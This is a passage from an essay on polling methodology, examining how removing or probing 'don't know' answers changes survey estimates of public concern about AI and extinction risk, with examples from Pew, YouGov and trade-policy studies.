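The filtered result is 826 out of 1,600, or 51.6 percent. If the unsure in each group had answered like the rest of their group, the share would have been 50 percent. Dropping more non-users than users therefore adds 1.6 points. If non-users made up a fifth of the sample, close to their share in Annenberg's survey, it would add only about one point.

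So the mix of people left out makes little difference here, and a pollster who knows who uses AI can remove that small error by weighting non-users back to their proper share. A more serious problem arises if the unsure differ from the decided people *in their own group*. If only 10 percent of the 300 unsure non-users would say "concerned", perhaps because they had never thought about AI, the share for all 2,000 people would be 46 percent, almost six points below the filtered result. Weighting by AI use would lower the estimate only to 50 percent, leaving an error of four points that no adjustment could detect.

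The example uses attitudes from 2023, when people who avoided AI were less worried about it. By 2026, non-users were more pessimistic than heavy users about AI's effect on the country, so filtering might now lower the concerned share instead of raising it.

Removing the unsure can also make opinion look more intense than it is. In the United States and Australia, the Pew Research Center tested adding answers such as "Never heard of this person" to questions about confidence in world leaders. The people who chose the new answers came mostly from the more moderate categories. Removing the unsure from YouGov's spring 2026 poll raises the share "very concerned" about extinction from 18 percent to about 22. If Pew's finding also applies to AI, most of the people removed would otherwise have said they were only "somewhat" or "not very" concerned.

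### What "real opinion" can mean

Whether a filtered result is better depends on what the pollster is trying to estimate. Someone who says a poll shows the public's "real" opinion may have any of these in mind:

| Meaning | Design that measures it best |
|---|---|
| A settled view, which the person would give again next month | Show "don't know", then ask the same people again weeks later |
| A lean, which the person would give under mild pressure | Ask "which way do you lean?" after "not sure" |
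| A judgment after information | Ask before and after a briefing with arguments from both sides |
| A vote | Offer likely voters the choice on the ballot, and press the undecided |

A filtered result comes closest to measuring settled views, since it removes people who admit to having none. But one interview can't show who would give the same answer again. Interviewing the same people twice can show this roughly. If only guessers switch sides, and a guesser has an even chance of switching on a two-sided question, the share of guessers is twice the share of people who switch. In Converse's typical question from the 1950s, about seven people in twenty changed sides, which would mean fourteen in twenty were guessing. This is an upper limit, because people also change their minds for good reasons or misunderstand a question the second time. No pollster seems to have published a calculation like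 this for AI and extinction.

A filtered result doesn't show which way unsure people lean, because it leaves them out. Their leans matter to a politician who wants to know how the public would react if AI risk suddenly dominated the news, since few people could stay undecided for long.

Opinions that people give after reading a briefing may be a good guide to what well-briefed citizens would want, but they are a poor guide to what people currently think. The Program for Public Consultation's finding that 79 percent favor testing AI programs is an example, and anyone who reports it as public opinion should say that respondents had read a briefing.

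Votes are the only kind of opinion that pollsters can check against an outcome. They are also the only case where some of the unsure don't matter, because people who stay home have no effect on a referendum, but it is hard to know who will stay home. Even among people who vote, an opinion on one issue may have little to do with the choice of candidate. In North Carolina's 2010 Senate race, the Republican Richard Burr supported free trade agreements and the Democrat Elaine Marshall opposed them. Among opponents of trade agreements who had thought about the subject, 61 percent still planned to vote for Burr. A candidate who favored strict AI rules could lose the same way, because of the economy, abortion or party loyalty.

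### Better ways to handle the unsure

The easiest remedy is to publish each result both as a share of all respondents and as a share of those with an opinion, along with the share who were unsure. This adds one line to a table and requires no new interviews. Readers can then calculate how far the unsure could move the result, but they can't tell which way those people lean, and reporters can still quote only the percentage that suits their story.

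A follow-up question can show which way unsure respondents lean. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, about 200 people, or 18 percent of the sample, were unsure, so asking them would have added a few seconds to the average interview. The margin of error for that group would have been large, about nine points either way, but because the group is a small part of the sample, it would have added less than two points to the margin for the overall share. The follow-up would have narrowed the possible range for the overall share from 18 points to about three.

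In Cobb and Nance's survey, 51 percent of people were at first neutral on trade agreements, and slightly more of the rest opposed the agreements than supported them. When the survey pushed the neutral people to choose a side, supporters became a majority. The result reversed because of people who mostly didn't think about trade.

Their leans also seem to have had little connection with their other political preferences. Almost seven in ten of those who leaned toward trade agreements planned to vote for Marshall, the candidate who opposed such agreements. A pollster can avoid the problem by publishing leaners' answers separately from those of people who gave an opinion at once.

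Cobb and Nance go further and treat the views of people who think about trade as more genuine. In that group of only about 110 people, opponents of trade agreements outnumbered supporters by about two to one. People who think often about trade probably include many who lost work because of it, so their views may differ from other people's because they have more at stake. A similar filter for AI would favor people who work with it or fear for their jobs. Cobb and Nance also acknowledge that they didn't randomly assign different versions of the survey, so they could not show how a filter or a forced choice would have affected the answers.

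Being pushed for an answer annoys some people. Elkjær and Wlezien asked respondents three of the policy questions a second time with the answer options swapped, so that people who had been able to say "don't know" now had to choose or skip. The overall results were similar to those of the main experiment, but the complaint about being forced to take a side on the estate tax came from this second round. Asking which way someone *leans* is gentler than repeating the original question without a "don't know" option, and it more accurately treats the answer as a leaning rather than a firm opinion.

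A certainty question takes more survey time because everyone has to answer it, and that adds up if a survey has thirty questions. It is still the best way to compare how firm the remaining opinions are on different subjects. Nearly everyone claims to be sure, so the answers are useful mainly for that comparison. A pollster with no room for the question can use Graham's rule and treat a high "don't know" share as a warning that the other answers are not firmly held.

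YouGov has tested a format for political knowledge questions that lets people state how certain they are as they answer. The test examined whether this narrows the gap between men and women in saying "don't know", and whether it discourages people from looking up the answers. In polls on AI, the advantage would be that a hesitant person could choose "somewhat concerned" and also mark herself as unsure.

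David Moore, a critic of conventional polling, asks people whether they would be upset if the government did the opposite of what they had just said they wanted. He calls an opinion "directive" if they would be and "permissive" if they wouldn't. This approach suits policy questions, such as whether to require tests before a company releases an AI system, but not the extinction question, where nobody is proposing the alternative.

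Briefing people before asking is the most expensive remedy. The Program for Public Consultation's approach takes many minutes of each respondent's time, and somebody has to write arguments that both sides accept as fair. A few sentences aren't enough, judging by GovAI's 2018 experiment, in which about 13 percent answered "don't know" whichever short message they had read. If a survey asks the question only after the briefing, it can't show whether the briefing helped the unsure form a view. Asking before and after would show that, although people may stick to their first answer to seem consistent. Briefing a random half of the sample avoids that problem but requires twice as many interviews.

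Pollsters could also split "not sure" into separate answers. Pew offered both "Never heard of this person" and "Not sure", and Sturgis and colleagues did something similar by asking people who had answered "neither" what they meant. An extinction question could offer "I haven't thought about it", "I've thought about it and can't decide" and "Nobody can know". Offering more answers outside the scale may lead more people to choose one. But pollsters could then leave out, with little loss, the people who had never thought about AI ending humanity, and still count those who had thought about it and couldn't decide.
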